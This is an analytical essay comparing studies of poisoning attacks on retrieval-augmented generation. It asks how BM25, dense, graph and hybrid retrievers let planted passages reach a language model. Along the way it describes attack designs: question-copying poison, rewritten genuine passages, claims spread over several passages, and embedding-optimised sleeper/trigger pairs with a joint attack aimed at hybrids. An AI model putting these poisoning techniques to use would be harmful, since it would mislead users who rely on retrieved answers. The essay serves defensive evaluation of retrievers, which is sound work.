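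BM25 has no term because it is the baseline. When D and G are both 0, the retriever is BM25, so each other retriever's coefficient is its difference from BM25. In an example from the documentation for a statistics package, statsmodels' *Patsy*, the baseline group's writing scores average 46.5 and another group's average 58.0, so the second group's coefficient is 11.5. The other baselines in the poisoning study are HotpotQA, k = 2, one database and Llama 4 Scout.

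The coefficient for the graph's effect on exposure is −0.170, which means exposure is 17 percentage points lower with the graph than with BM25. If BM25 exposed 90% of questions on average, the graph would expose 73%. These rates are hypothetical, because the coefficient gives only the difference between the two methods.

### Exposure and attack success

The table gives the main coefficients in percentage points.

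| Change | Exposure | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Dense retrieval instead of BM25 | −4.0 | −7.3 |
| Graph retrieval instead of BM25 | −17.0 | −14.3 |
| k = 5 instead of k = 2 | +9.2 | between −4.4 and +4.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | no effect possible | +16.9 |

The range for retrieval depth (k) is inferred from the study's list of the five largest coefficients for attack success. Retrieval depth is not on the list, and the smallest coefficient listed is 4.4 points.

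The graph lowered exposure by almost twice as much as raising k from 2 to 5 increased it. Exposure can't fall as k rises, so the size of the increase is more informative than its direction. The increase was evidently limited because most of the poisoned documents in the top five were already in the top two.

The dense retriever's two figures match less closely than the graph's. Attack success fell by 7.3 points, but poison stopped reaching the prompt for only 4% of questions, which can account for about 4 points of the drop at most. The rest must come from questions where the poison still reached the prompt. BGE may have ranked the poison lower for those questions, or retrieved better genuine passages alongside it.

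The language model can't affect exposure, because it runs only after retrieval. But switching from Llama 4 Scout to gpt-oss-120b raised attack success by more than switching from BM25 to graph retrieval lowered it. On these averages, an operator who made both changes would end up slightly worse off. Both models date from 2025, and the difference between newer ones may be larger or smaller.

### What the systems answered instead

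The study classifies each reply as a refusal, a correct answer or a successful attack. When an attack no longer succeeds, the reply must therefore be a refusal or a correct answer, and the coefficients show which.

| Change | Refusals | Correct answers | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense instead of BM25 | −2.5 | +9.8 | −7.3 |
| Graph instead of BM25 | +7.8 | +6.5 | −14.3 |
| Graph instead of dense | +10.3 | −3.3 | −7.0 |
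| gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | −8.0 | −8.8 | +16.9 |

Each row adds up to zero, apart from a rounding error of 0.1 in the last one. The third row is the second minus the first.

With dense retrieval, successful attacks fell compared with BM25, and correct answers rose by even more because the system also refused slightly less often. With graph retrieval, an increase in refusals accounted for over half of the drop in successful attacks.

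Graph retrieval's attack success rate was 7 points lower than dense retrieval's, entirely because it refused more often. Its share of correct answers was also 3.3 points lower. Which is better depends on the use. A museum visitor who gets no date for the lighthouse can ask at the desk, while one who gets the wrong date has no reason to. Dense retrieval did better for a system that has to answer most questions.

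Pereira and colleagues suggest that the graph's passages may have been harder to reconcile into a single answer, which made the models more cautious. The graph might also have returned passages that didn't contain the answer, though it almost certainly wasn't worse than BM25 at finding useful text overall, since correct answers rose by 6.5 points. Running the same questions without poison would have shown how many of the extra refusals were related to the attack.

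All 432 of the study's configurations contained poison, so it had no clean runs for comparison. This also makes attack success harder to interpret. The rows add up to zero because the categories leave no room for a wrong answer that the attacker did not choose. Either such answers were equally common in every set-up, which is unlikely, or the study counted them as successful attacks. If it counted them that way, BGE's 9.8 extra points of correct answers could come partly from ordinary search quality, and some of BM25's "successful attacks" could be mistakes that it would have caused in a clean archive.

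Raising the retrieval depth k from 2 to 5 lowered refusals by 5.4 points, so correct answers and successful attacks together rose by 5.4 points. Successful attacks rose by at most 4.4 points, so correct answers must have risen by at least 1 point, even though poisoned documents reached the prompt more often.

The language models differed in more than their willingness to answer. Gpt-oss-120b's share of correct answers was 8.8 points lower than Llama 4 Scout's. Replacing refusals with guesses could not have lowered that share, so on some questions gpt-oss-120b gave the wrong answer where Llama 4 Scout gave the right one from the same kind of evidence.

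### A large advantage on MS MARCO and a small one on HotpotQA

The reported 14.3-point drop in attack success with the graph is an average over two question sets, so the drop could be very different on each. For example, drops of 25 points on MS MARCO and 3.6 points on HotpotQA would give the same average.

To look for such differences, the researchers fitted a second regression to attack success with interaction terms, which measure how much the effect of one factor changes when another factor changes. They averaged the absolute values of the coefficients for each combination of factors. Question set and retriever had the largest average, at 0.155, followed by question set, retriever and retrieval depth, at 0.134. The next averages were 0.077 for question set, language model and retriever; 0.070 for question set and language model; and 0.056 for retriever and depth.

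These figures give only a rough ranking. A model with all interactions of up to three factors has around 150 coefficients to estimate from 432 results. Random errors also don't cancel out in an average of absolute values, so every combination would score above zero even if none mattered. But the top two score well above the rest, and the plain averages are consistent with this.

On MS MARCO, BM25 had the highest exposure and the graph the lowest. Poisoned passages also led genuine ones by much less with BGE and the graph than with BM25. Attack success followed the same pattern, and correct answers increased most on this dataset.

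On HotpotQA, exposure was high with every retriever and close to 100% at larger depths, which left little room for a better retriever to show an advantage. When poison was retrieved, it had a large lead over the genuine passages, and the lead was largest with the graph. HotpotQA was also where the graph led to the most refusals, so some of the graph's benefit there probably came from the language model declining to answer when given poisoned passages.

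The ceiling on HotpotQA also appears in an experiment by Zou and colleagues. When they planted false claims without copying the question into them, the claims filled almost every place in the prompt on HotpotQA, but only 36% of the places on MS MARCO. This is probably because each genuine HotpotQA passage covers only part of a question, while a poisoned passage written for that question can cover all of it. An MS MARCO question more often has a single web passage that answers it directly, and that passage can match the question as well as the poisoned one does.

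A museum archive could behave like either set, depending on the question. A question about when the lighthouse entered service can be answered from one page, but a question about who was harbour master when the lighthouse entered service needs two. A single poisoned page that mentions both the harbour master and the lighthouse would match the second question better than either genuine page.

The question set is also missing from the five largest coefficients, so on its own it changed average attack success by no more than 4.4 points. It matters because it changes how much the retriever affects attack success. Someone who ran this experiment only on HotpotQA might have concluded that the choice of retriever hardly matters.

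### A second database, clean or poisoned

Many systems search more than one source, and the study is unusual in testing what happens when only some of them contain poison. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, 2026), a follow-up that reuses the study's setups, explains that the second database holds the same dataset as the first. A clean second database therefore adds no new facts, but it gives genuine passages, and not poisoned ones, another chance to reach the prompt.

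| Change | Correct answers | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a clean second database | +6.0 | −4.4 |
| Poisoning the second database too | −6.6 | +6.2 |
| Both changes together | −0.6 | +1.8 |

The copy no longer helped when it was poisoned too. A system with two poisoned databases did about as badly as a system with one, and perhaps slightly worse.

Exposure stayed high in all three arrangements, so the databases mainly affected what else the prompt contained and the order in which it appeared. On average, the poisoned passages ranked lowest when one of the two databases was clean. Their lead over genuine passages was largest when both databases were poisoned.

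The result means that a backup copy helps only if the attacker can't write to it. Two databases that update from the same wiki will soon contain the same poison. The experiment doesn't show how much a second source with its own independent documents would help, though there is some evidence that it would. *MIRAGE* (2025) reports a test that used one poisoned document and k = 5 and increased the number of differently worded documents giving the correct answer from one to five. The attack became steadily less effective with each addition but still worked.

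### Why chunk size made no difference

Chunk size and overlap had no consistent effect on any measure, but the study compared only two fairly similar sizes and overlaps. Passages in MS MARCO and HotpotQA are usually a paragraph or less, so most of them probably fitted into one chunk at either size. Chunking could still matter for long documents or with chunks of 100 tokens.

The four combinations of chunk size and overlap gave nearly the same results, so they are close to four repeats of the same test, and the 432 configurations provide about as much evidence as 108 distinct ones. The follow-up dropped chunking as a factor and tested 108 configurations.

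### How certain the differences are

The study's tables give coefficients without standard errors or confidence intervals, so readers can't tell how uncertain each estimate is. In an example from statsmodels, one group's coefficient is 11.5, with a 95% interval from 5.1 to 18.0, so that group very probably differs from the baseline. Another group's coefficient is 1.7, with an interval from −3.6 to 7.1, so it may not differ at all.

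A rough calculation gives some idea of the uncertainty. For a rate p measured on N questions, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

With 100 questions and a rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 points, so the usual 95% interval is about 10 points either side. This is slightly too narrow. In simulations with 100 questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that such intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Differences of a few points between two single configurations therefore mean very little.

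The coefficients are more precise than this, because each one averages over many configurations. But adding configurations improves precision less than adding questions would. The study produced 43,200 replies from only 200 questions, each asked in 216 configurations. If BM25 does badly on a particular question about a film director, it will probably do badly on it at every chunk size and with both language models.

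Dense retrieval lowered exposure by 4 points, or a net eight questions out of 200. How easily chance could explain that drop depends on how consistently the retrievers differ from one question to the next. Suppose for simplicity that each question gives one result per retriever. If BGE, the dense retriever, kept the poison out on eight questions where BM25 let it in, and never did the reverse, chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. If BGE did better than BM25 on 16 questions and worse on eight, the net difference would be the same, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. The published coefficient is consistent with both cases.

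The graph's 17-point advantage in exposure would be a net 34 questions, which is much harder to attribute to chance, so it is probably real on these questions. The dense retriever's advantage in exposure might not be real, but its 9.8-point effect on correct answers is better supported.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting paired differences with their standard errors. The results here can be paired because every retriever was given the same questions. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) used paired tests to compare retrievers under prompt injection, in which the planted document carries instructions for the language model. On 55 questions, attacks tended to work better with dense retrieval than with BM25, the opposite of the result here. But the tests showed that nearly all of the difference came from one type of attack, which an overall average would have hidden.

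### Score margins on different scales

Pereira and colleagues also compare score margins, meaning how far the poison scores above genuine passages. They treat the smaller margins with BGE and the graph as a sign that poison competes less well in those retrievers. This is the weakest part of the comparison because the retrievers score on different scales.

*Bringing Agentic Search to Earth Observation Data Discovery (2026)* describes BM25 scores and neural similarity scores as incompatible for this reason, and rescales both before combining them. BGE's scores can also fall in a narrow range. BAAI, its developer, says that similarities from an early version, *bge-base-en* (2023), fall roughly between 0.6 and 1, even for unrelated sentences, and that only their order matters. With that version, one passage could therefore hardly lead another by more than 0.4. In the museum example, the poisoned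 passage beat the genuine one by 2.4 points under BM25. A lead of 0.2 with BGE would look far smaller but could be more decisive.

Rescaling the scores would only partly help. A common method sets the highest score for a question to 1 and the lowest to 0, so the margin depends on how low the worst passage scored, which has nothing to do with the poison. Margins are more useful for comparing question sets or database arrangements with the same retriever. Exposure and rank can be compared across retrievers because every retriever puts its passages in order.

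### A graph with few details

The study found the largest effect for the graph retriever, which it describes in the least detail. This retriever uses connections between related documents, but the description doesn't make clear how the software decides that two documents are related, where a search begins or how links change a passage's rank.

Those choices could determine the result. If links come from citations or hyperlinks, the search may never reach a planted passage, whereas links based on shared names would immediately connect it to genuine pages. Graph retrieval might also reserve some of the k places for neighbours of the first passages it finds. That would leave fewer places for passages that rank well only because they match the question, much like choosing a smaller k.

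If the graph's advantage comes from relying on citations, it would last until an attacker managed to plant citations too. If the graph only leaves fewer places for direct matches, lowering k would give a defender nearly the same protection. Without knowing which explanation applies, a defender can't assume that another document-link graph would produce the same 17-point reduction.

### Poison that suits BM25's weakness

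The choice of attack also favoured the alternatives to BM25. Pereira and colleagues wrote their poisoned passages to share words with the questions, much as an attacker targeting BM25 would. An attacker targeting BGE could instead use embedding-optimised passages, and one targeting the graph could plant several documents that link to one another.

The study therefore compares an attack close to BM25's worst case with attacks well short of the worst case for the other two. The comparison is still useful because many attackers won't know which retriever a system uses, and copying words from the expected question takes little effort and no access to anything. BGE and the graph did better on average against such an attacker, but the averages don't show which retriever would be safest against someone who had studied it.

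Pereira and colleagues also claim protection only against the attack they evaluated. They call for tests with stealthier attacks, attacks that adapt to the system, larger question sets, reranking and hybrid retrieval. Ordinary poisoned documents are less successful against extracted graphs, but attacks adapted to those graphs have recovered much of the lost success. None of these studies tested an equivalent attack on a document-link graph.

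Even against word-matching poison, the dense retriever's advantage depends on how the attacker uses the words. Sung and colleagues planted documents that copied the question in full. For every SciFact question, at least one of these documents reached the top ten with a small BGE model, as it did with BM25.

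## How the wording of the poison changes the comparison

The dense retriever's small advantage over BM25 in the 432-configuration study applies to one style of poison. When the attacker words the poison differently, the gap can widen, close or reverse.

### Copying the question

Sung and colleagues found almost no gap between BM25 and BGE-small, a dense retriever with 33 million parameters. They planted five documents for each of 623 questions. In the main version of the test, the planted documents copied the question and then added a stray command to the language model, such as an order to translate its reply.

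They measured ranking quality with nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain). A common form for the top ten is

$$\text{nDCG@10}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here r_i is the relevance of the document at rank i, and Z is the sum for the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1. If a question has one relevant document and five planted documents push it from first to sixth, the score falls from 1 to 0.36.

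| Collection | Retriever | nDCG, clean | nDCG, question only | nDCG, question and command | Exposure, question and command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | BM25 | 0.662 | 0.255 | 0.255 | 100% |
| SciFact | BGE-small | 0.713 | 0.269 | 0.271 | 100% |
| NFCorpus | BM25 | 0.308 | 0.177 | 0.181 | 87.6% |
| NFCorpus | BGE-small | 0.345 | 0.137 | 0.205 | 98.8% |

On SciFact, both retrievers kept just under 40% of their original score, about what we would expect if planted documents usually took the first five places. BM25 still returned a relevant document in its top ten for 74% of questions, compared with 80% before the attack. A system that used only the top five documents would have lost most of that evidence.

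On NFCorpus, the dense retriever was more exposed. BM25 kept the planted documents out of the top ten for 40 questions, while BGE-small did so for only four. Short questions probably explain some of BM25's successes, but the set-up may also have helped, because Sung and colleagues fixed BM25's vocabulary and word weights before adding the planted documents. Copying a question word that appeared in no genuine document therefore did not raise a planted document's score. In an ordinary index rebuilt after the attack, a word that occurred only in the five planted documents would have a rarity weight of about 6.5, and those documents would probably rank first.

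Another of their results fits this explanation. When they planted documents for every question at once, BM25's exposure on NFCorpus rose to 97.2%. Extra documents can't improve a planted document's rank while the word weights stay fixed, so the weights or vocabulary probably changed in that test. BM25's advantage on NFCorpus might therefore mostly disappear in a working system.

### What follows the copied question

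On NFCorpus, the command after the question reduced the damage to BGE-small's ranking, probably because the unrelated text moved the passage's vector away from the question's.

Dilution could explain why a copied question did so much worse in Tamber and Lin's tests, which put it in front of random passages. For BGE-base, a larger model from the same family, one copy brought the passage into the top five only 1.6% of the time. The rate rose to 9.5% when they replaced the random passage with an equally long jumble of words, perhaps because a jumble has no subject to compete with the question. Dilution is probably not the only reason, because the collections also differed greatly in size and Tamber and Lin planted one passage at a time instead of five.

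The position of the copied question also affects dense retrieval. When the question was inserted into a random passage, one version of the retriever E5 ranked that passage in the top five 18% of the time with the question at the start, 3% with it in the middle and 37% with it at the end. BM25 would give all three passages the same score.

An attacker who follows the question with a false answer avoids most of this dilution, since the answer is about the same subject. Sung and colleagues instead added a command unrelated to that subject, so their test may understate how well ordinary question-copying poison works on dense retrievers.

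### Knowing only part of the question

Attackers often have to guess what users will ask, so Sung and colleagues also planted documents that contained only two or four randomly chosen words from the question, plus the unrelated command. They tested these on a hybrid retriever that combined BM25's ranking with that of latent semantic analysis, an older method that builds vectors based on which words tend to occur together, so the results can't show whether BM25 or dense retrieval better resists documents that copy only part of the question.

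| Questions | Average usable words | Exposure, two words | Exposure, four words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, all | 8.3 | 50.7% | 94.0% |
| SciFact, eight or more usable words | 10.6 | 39.5% | 89.5% |
| NFCorpus, all | 2.5 | 84.8% | 90.1% |

The long SciFact questions are the best test because two words make up only about a fifth of each question, and four words about two fifths. On NFCorpus, two words covered every usable word in 58% of the questions, so the attacker often had the whole question.

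To defend the hybrid retriever, Sung and colleagues tested a filter that rejects documents containing at least 95% of the question's words, with rare words counting more. It removed every poisoned document that contained a full copy of the question. On the clean collections, it lowered nDCG from 0.465 to 0.440 on SciFact and from 0.267 to 0.134 on NFCorpus. The drop on NFCorpus was larger because a good document about a two-word question will often contain both words.

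The filter also missed many partial copies. Documents containing four of the question's words still reached the top ten for 78% of SciFact questions. Lowering the threshold to 40% reduced that to 5%, but it also made the search far less useful, with nDCG on the clean collection falling to 0.082.

### Rewriting a genuine passage

An attacker can also take a genuine passage and change what it claims while keeping most of its words. *RAGuard* tested this on 1,000 NQ questions, using a language model to add invented facts to genuine passages, reverse key facts or introduce false reasoning steps. An attack succeeded if the rewritten passage ranked above the genuine one and misled GPT-4o-mini.

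Attacks succeeded 10% of the time against the dense retriever and never against BM25. The 10% rate comes from only 69 questions, so it is about seven successful attacks. The table converts the published rates into counts.

| Poisoning level | Questions counted | Right passage in top five, BM25 | Right passage in top five, dense | Successful attacks, BM25 | Successful attacks, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
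| 5% | 33 | 7.0% | 26.8% | 0 | 2 |
| 10% | 69 | 7.0% | 25.9% | 0 | 7 |
| 20% | 139 | 7.5% | 25.6% | 0 | 4 |
| 30% | 190 | 7.1% | 25.6% | 2 | 10 |

*RAGuard* attributes BM25's result to the keywords that the rewriting preserved. The genuine and rewritten passages contain the same words from the question, so the attack barely affects BM25's ranking. But if this is right, BM25 should be easier to fool in one respect. If the museum's passage about the Marrow light gave the year as 1884 instead of 1871, its BM25 score would still be 9.625, because the year is not in the question. The two versions would tie, and the false one could rank first.

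The alternative explanation is that BM25 found few relevant passages of any kind, since its recall was only 6.8% even before the attack. If it found rewritten passages equally rarely, and they misled the model equally often once retrieved, successful attacks should fall in proportion to recall. At 10% poisoning, the dense retriever had seven successful attacks, so we would expect about two for BM25 (7 × 7.0 / 25.9). Across all four poisoning levels, the dense retriever had 23, so we would expect about six for BM25, which had two. That difference could be chance, so poor retrieval can explain most of BM25's apparent safety on NQ.

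Poor retrieval alone can't explain why so few attacks on BM25 succeeded on NFCorpus. Both retrievers did badly there. BM25 put the right passage in the top five for 1.6% of questions, and the dense retriever did so for 2.1%. Among 2,481 questions, about 20 attacks on the dense retriever succeeded and at most one on BM25, where about 15 would be expected if poor retrieval were the only cause.

One possible reason is length. If the attacker made the museum's passage 50% longer by adding an invented sentence with none of the question's words, its BM25 score would fall from 9.6 to 8.4, and the genuine version would rank higher. *RAGuard* would count that as a failed attack, even if both versions reached the model. But if the new sentence mentioned "lighthouse", the score would rise to 11.8. So preserved keywords can sometimes make BM25 rank the genuine version first, but they don't keep the rewritten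 version out of the prompt.

### A direct comparison of four wordings

A better test measures how often each retriever returns rewritten poison. Pan, Pan and colleagues (2023) did this with BM25 and the dense retriever DPR in *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*. They used 1,500 NQ questions with 21 million Wikipedia passages, and 1,534 COVID-19 questions with 3.3 million news passages. GPT-3.5 wrote one fake document per question in each of four styles. The table shows exposure with k = 10.

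| Style of fake document | NQ, BM25 | NQ, DPR | COVID-19 news, BM25 | COVID-19 news, DPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine passage, lightly revised | 72.5% | 67.1% | 60.7% | 40.4% |
| False answer restated ten times | 96.8% | 48.9% | 94.4% | 54.7% |
| New passage supporting a false answer | 29.4% | 49.7% | 75.6% | 18.6% |
| New passage with no set answer | 57.9% | 63.1% | 49.3% | 25.5% |

BM25 returned revised passages more often than DPR on both question sets, which counts against the idea that preserved keywords protect it. However, the revisions may have favored BM25 by adding words from the question. In a published example, GPT-3.5 revised an article about a vaccine trial by inserting a sentence that nearly repeated the question and gave the false answer. A revision that only changed a number would not add the question's words.

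Poisoned documents that restated the false answer affected BM25 far more than DPR. Each restatement tends to repeat the question's main words, and a word mentioned ten times adds nearly as much as it can to a BM25 score. Answer accuracy also fell further with BM25. When GPT-3.5 answered the NQ questions from the top ten passages, accuracy dropped from 28.2% to 3.5% with BM25 and from 37.1% to 23.7% with DPR.

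When the poison consisted of new passages written to support a false answer, DPR was more exposed on NQ, which was part of its training data, and BM25 was more exposed on the news set. In each case, the more exposed retriever had also led to more accurate answers before the attack. The success of a false passage that doesn't copy the question seems to depend on how well the retriever finds text on the right subject, true or false.

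In the last style, GPT-3.5 wrote a passage to answer the question, and some of these passages were wrong by accident. The wrong passages reached the top ten about as often as the deliberate fakes, so a collection that takes in machine-written text can have much the same problem without an attacker.

DPR also makes dense retrieval look safer than it often is, since it returned only about half as many planted passages as Contriever in the test by Chen and colleagues. If BM25 had been compared with Contriever instead, it might have looked like the safer retriever for more of these styles.

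### False documents that lack the exact words

BM25 has an advantage when a false document resembles the right one in meaning but not in its exact terms. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) used business questions with precise identifying words and a collection containing such misleading documents. In one comparison on about 150 questions, with ten documents retrieved, BM25 scored 81.9% on the benchmark's combined measure, compared with 73.0% for HippoRAG 2 and 66.5% for dense retrieval.

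Dense retrieval evidently tended to retrieve the misleading documents. In a check of 90 questions, its top ten results included 57 of the 431 documents confirmed as useful and 115 of the misleading ones. BM25 still outperformed dense retrieval when the researchers paraphrased the questions, by 60% to 50% on the larger of two tests.

These scores suggest that BM25 is the safer choice against errors about a similar product, person or case, which a dense retriever may place very close to the right one. However, the scores measure search and answer quality, not attack success, and they don't show that BM25 would resist a deliberate attacker, who could add the identifying words.

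### Spreading the claim over several passages

Each poisoned passage described so far contains a complete false claim. In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, the follow-up to the 432-configuration study, Pereira and colleagues spread the claim over five passages. Each was meant to be about 120 words long, with only 19–29 words supporting the false answer. One passage might treat the claim as background, while another blurred the difference between the right and wrong answers. All five kept the question's main words.

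The researchers used the same 100 question pairs, retrievers and language models as before. The table shows how the difference from BM25 changed, in percentage points.

| Difference from BM25 | One direct claim | Claim spread over five passages |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure, graph | −17.0 | −6.8 |
| Attack success, graph | −14.3 | −6.4 |
| Exposure, dense | −4.0 | between −3.5 and +3.5 |
| Attack success, dense | −7.3 | between −6.4 and +6.4 |
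| Correct answers, dense | +9.8 | +4.5 |

The ranges are inferred from the study's lists of the five largest effects, which leave out the dense retriever. The document-link graph lost more than half of its advantage on both measures. The dense retriever still produced more correct answers than BM25, but its lead shrank by more than half. Its protection on MS MARCO also weakened as k increased.

Part of this change may come from the number of passages. The first study apparently planted one per question and the follow-up five, which gave the poison more chances to reach the prompt regardless of its wording. Planting five direct claims per question would have separated the effects of wording and number. Still, raising k from 2 to 5 increased attack success by 7.6 points in the follow-up, compared with at most 4.4 in the first study, as we would expect if mild passages reinforce one another.

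### Why the findings can all be correct

In the first study, the dense retriever's advantage in exposure was only 4 points on average. Pereira and colleagues put the question and false claim in the first sentence and then repeated the question's key terms, which tends to raise a document's BM25 score. Sung and colleagues planted five copies in collections of a few thousand documents, which was enough to overwhelm either retriever. The small average advantage in one set-up doesn't conflict with finding none in another.

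The studies also measured different things. The dense retriever's clearest benefit in the 432 configurations was in the model's answers, whereas Sung and colleagues measured only retrieval. A dense retriever can return as much poison as BM25 and still give the model better genuine passages to weigh against it. BGE-small did rank relevant documents better than BM25 on both of Sung and colleagues' clean collections.

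The choice of dense model also matters. BGE-small returned almost all the copied questions it was tested on, while DPR missed about half of the restated answers.

Embedding-optimised poison reverses the comparison more sharply, because BM25 matches words and the poison may share few or none with the question. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) planted pairs of optimised passages in a collection of security questions and answers, and both passages in a pair reached the dense retriever's top five in 19 of 50 attacks. Thornton did not test BM25 alone, but the earlier experiments with passages aimed at many questions found BM25 exposure of 0–3%.

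The table shows the results for each kind of poison. Figures are exposure unless marked as attack success. Collections, values of k and numbers of planted passages differ between rows, so the table can't be used to rank the kinds of poison by danger. "Inferred" marks a result that is suggested by how the retriever works but was not measured in any experiment described here.

| Kind of poison | BM25 | Dense | Document-link graph | Extracted knowledge graph |
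|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question copied | Measured: 88–100% | Measured: 99–100% with BGE-small | Measured: 17 points below BM25 in a separate study | Measured: 11–46% attack success |
| False answer restated ten times | Measured: 94–97% | Measured: 49–55% with DPR | Untested | Untested |
| Genuine passage revised | Measured: 61–73% | Measured: 40–67% with DPR | Inferred: high if links follow shared names | Measured: 91% attack success when the edits replaced the original |
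| New passage supporting a false answer | Measured: 29–76% | Measured: 19–50% with DPR | Untested | Untested |
| Claim spread over five passages | Measured: generally the most exposed of the three tested | Measured: within 3.5 points of BM25 | Measured: 7 points below BM25 | Untested |
| Embedding-optimised, aimed at many questions | Measured: 0–3% | Measured: 0–99%, depending on the model | Inferred: high only if a vulnerable dense model starts the search | Inferred: low, if extraction drops the optimised words |
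| Written for an extracted graph | Untested | Measured: about 80% attack success on ordinary RAG | Untested | Measured: 11–95% attack success, depending on the attack and search mode |

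## Combining BM25 with dense retrieval

BM25 usually doesn't retrieve poisoned passages optimised for a dense retriever, because they contain few of the question's words. A hybrid retriever, which ranks passages by both scores, might therefore keep them out of the results. But copying the question into a poisoned passage raises both scores, so combining them shouldn't help much against that kind of poison.

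### Two ways to combine rankings

A weighted sum rescales both scores to the same range, usually 0 to 1, and adds them:

$$\text{score}=\alpha\,\hat{s}_{\text{dense}}+(1-\alpha)\,\hat{s}_{\text{BM25}},\qquad \hat{s}=\frac{s-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}$$

Here α is the weight on the dense score, and s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest scores among the candidate passages for that question.

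Reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) ignores the scores and uses only each passage's rank in the two lists:

$$\text{RRF}=\frac{1}{60+r_{\text{BM25}}}+\frac{1}{60+r_{\text{dense}}}$$

The constant 60 keeps a document ranked first from counting for much more than one ranked second. *The Fusion Tax* (2026), a study of when hybrid retrieval makes ordinary searches worse, treats 60 as the default and rescales each retriever's scores over its top 100 passages.

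Suppose the harbour museum's archive contains two poisoned passages about the lighthouse, one that copies the question and one optimised for the embedding model. The system passes three passages to the language model, and α is 0.5. Rescaled scores are in brackets.

| Passage | BM25 | Cosine similarity | Weighted sum | RRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-copying poison | 12.0 (1.00) | 0.84 (0.80) | 0.90 | 0.0325 |
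| Lighthouse page | 9.6 (0.80) | 0.81 (0.70) | 0.75 | 0.0320 |
| Harbour master's log | 6.0 (0.50) | 0.78 (0.60) | 0.55 | 0.0315 |
| Embedding-optimised poison | 0 (0) | 0.90 (1.00) | 0.50 | 0.0164 |
| Ferry timetable | 2.4 (0.20) | 0.60 (0) | 0.10 | 0.0310 |

The embedding-optimised passage ranks first on cosine similarity alone. It drops to fourth under the weighted sum and to last under RRF, where it gets no score from BM25's list because it shares no words with the question. It no longer reaches the model under either hybrid. The question-copying passage rises from second under dense retrieval to first under both hybrids.

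The weighted sum's protection against poisoning depends on α. When α is 0.7, the embedding-optimised passage scores 0.70 and the harbour master's log scores 0.57, so the poisoned passage is back in the top three.

### Why BM25 scores need rescaling

Without rescaling, BM25 scores would dominate the sum because they have no fixed ceiling. If the museum added the raw scores, BM25 would decide the order of the top three even with 90% of the weight on the dense score. The system would be little more than BM25 and just as easy to fool with copied words, although it would look well defended because the embedding-optimised poison would come fourth. A fixed α would also balance the two scores differently for different questions, since long questions tend to produce higher BM25 scores than short ones.

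The exact method of rescaling matters less. Bruch, Gai and Ingber (2022) show in *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval* that switching between common methods has much the same effect as changing α. However, they studied ordinary searches, and an attacker can interfere with the rescaling. If the museum's question-copying passage contained the question twice, its BM25 score would rise to 16.5 and set a new maximum. The genuine lighthouse page's rescaled BM25 score would then fall from 0.80 to 0.58 without any change to its text.

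This trick doesn't work on RRF, because a passage in first place gets the same credit however far ahead its score is. Bruch and colleagues consider this a weakness, since the gaps between scores carry useful information. In their tests, a tuned weighted sum ranked passages better than RRF did.

### Fifty attacks on a security archive

The best-known result in favour of hybrid retrieval comes from Thornton, whose attack uses two coordinated documents. The sleeper is mostly ordinary text on the subject, and the trigger contains the harmful advice, such as how to bypass a company's login checks. A search procedure changed up to 15% of each document's tokens to move its vector, and a limit on how improbable the text could be kept it readable.

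The collection held 67,941 questions and answers about computer security, and the dense retriever used an OpenAI embedding model. Retrieval counted as successful only if both documents reached the top five for the target question. It succeeded in 19 of 50 attacks (38%) with dense retrieval alone, and in none with a weighted sum at α = 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. Thornton attributes the drop to BM25's word matching, which the search did not optimise for.

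Zero successes in 50 attacks is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, and testing three weightings adds little certainty because all three used the same attacks. A bigger problem is that an attack counted as a success only if both documents, the sleeper and the trigger, were retrieved. With dense retrieval, at least one of them reached the top five in 72% of attacks, but there is no matching figure for the hybrids. The trigger might do harm by itself. When Thornton put only the sleeper into the prompts of five language models, none produced harmful output, but Thornton did not run the same test with only the trigger.

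The sleeper may also have been easy to displace. According to the published formula, the search makes the sleeper look harmless by moving its vector away from the target question. BM25 may therefore have caused some or all of the drop to 0% by pushing the sleeper out of the top five while the trigger stayed in.

### An attack aimed at both scores

Thornton then tried to defeat the hybrid. Adding keywords to the documents failed in all 25 combinations of keyword density and α. A joint attack, which searched for words that would raise both the dense and BM25 scores, worked much better. The table compares it with the original attack. "Stealthy" means that the documents also stayed out of the results for most harmless questions.

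| Weight on dense score (α) | Original attack, both retrieved | Original attack, retrieved and stealthy | Joint attack, both retrieved | Joint attack, retrieved and stealthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (dense only) | 38% | 6% | not tested | not tested |
| 0.7 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 36% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 44% |

Hybrid retrieval cut the original attack's success rate from 38% to 0%, but the joint attack did better against the hybrid than the original attack did against dense retrieval. Counting retrieval alone, the joint attack succeeded every time, compared with 38% for the original attack on dense retrieval. When stealth was also required, the rates were 20–44% and 6%. The paper's summary makes the hybrid look roughly as safe as dense retrieval, even against a well-informed attacker, because it compares the 38%, which counts retrieval alone, with the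 20–44%, which also requires stealth.

That comparison isn't fair to the hybrid either, because the joint attack was tested on a sample of only 2,000 documents. If 34 genuine answers in the full collection could have outranked a planted document, the sample would contain about one of them on average. The smaller collection probably made the planted documents easier to retrieve. It may also have made stealth harder, since they had less competition on harmless questions too. Running the original attack on the same sample would have shown how much of the difference came from the sample's size.

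The 25 joint attacks at each weighting also covered only five scenarios, with five random starts for each. Thornton, the sole author, recommends an α of 0.5 or less. But the original attack failed at all three hybrid weightings, and the joint attack succeeded most often when BM25 had the most weight. If anything, these results support an α of 0.7, although the difference between five and 11 successes out of 25 could be due to chance.

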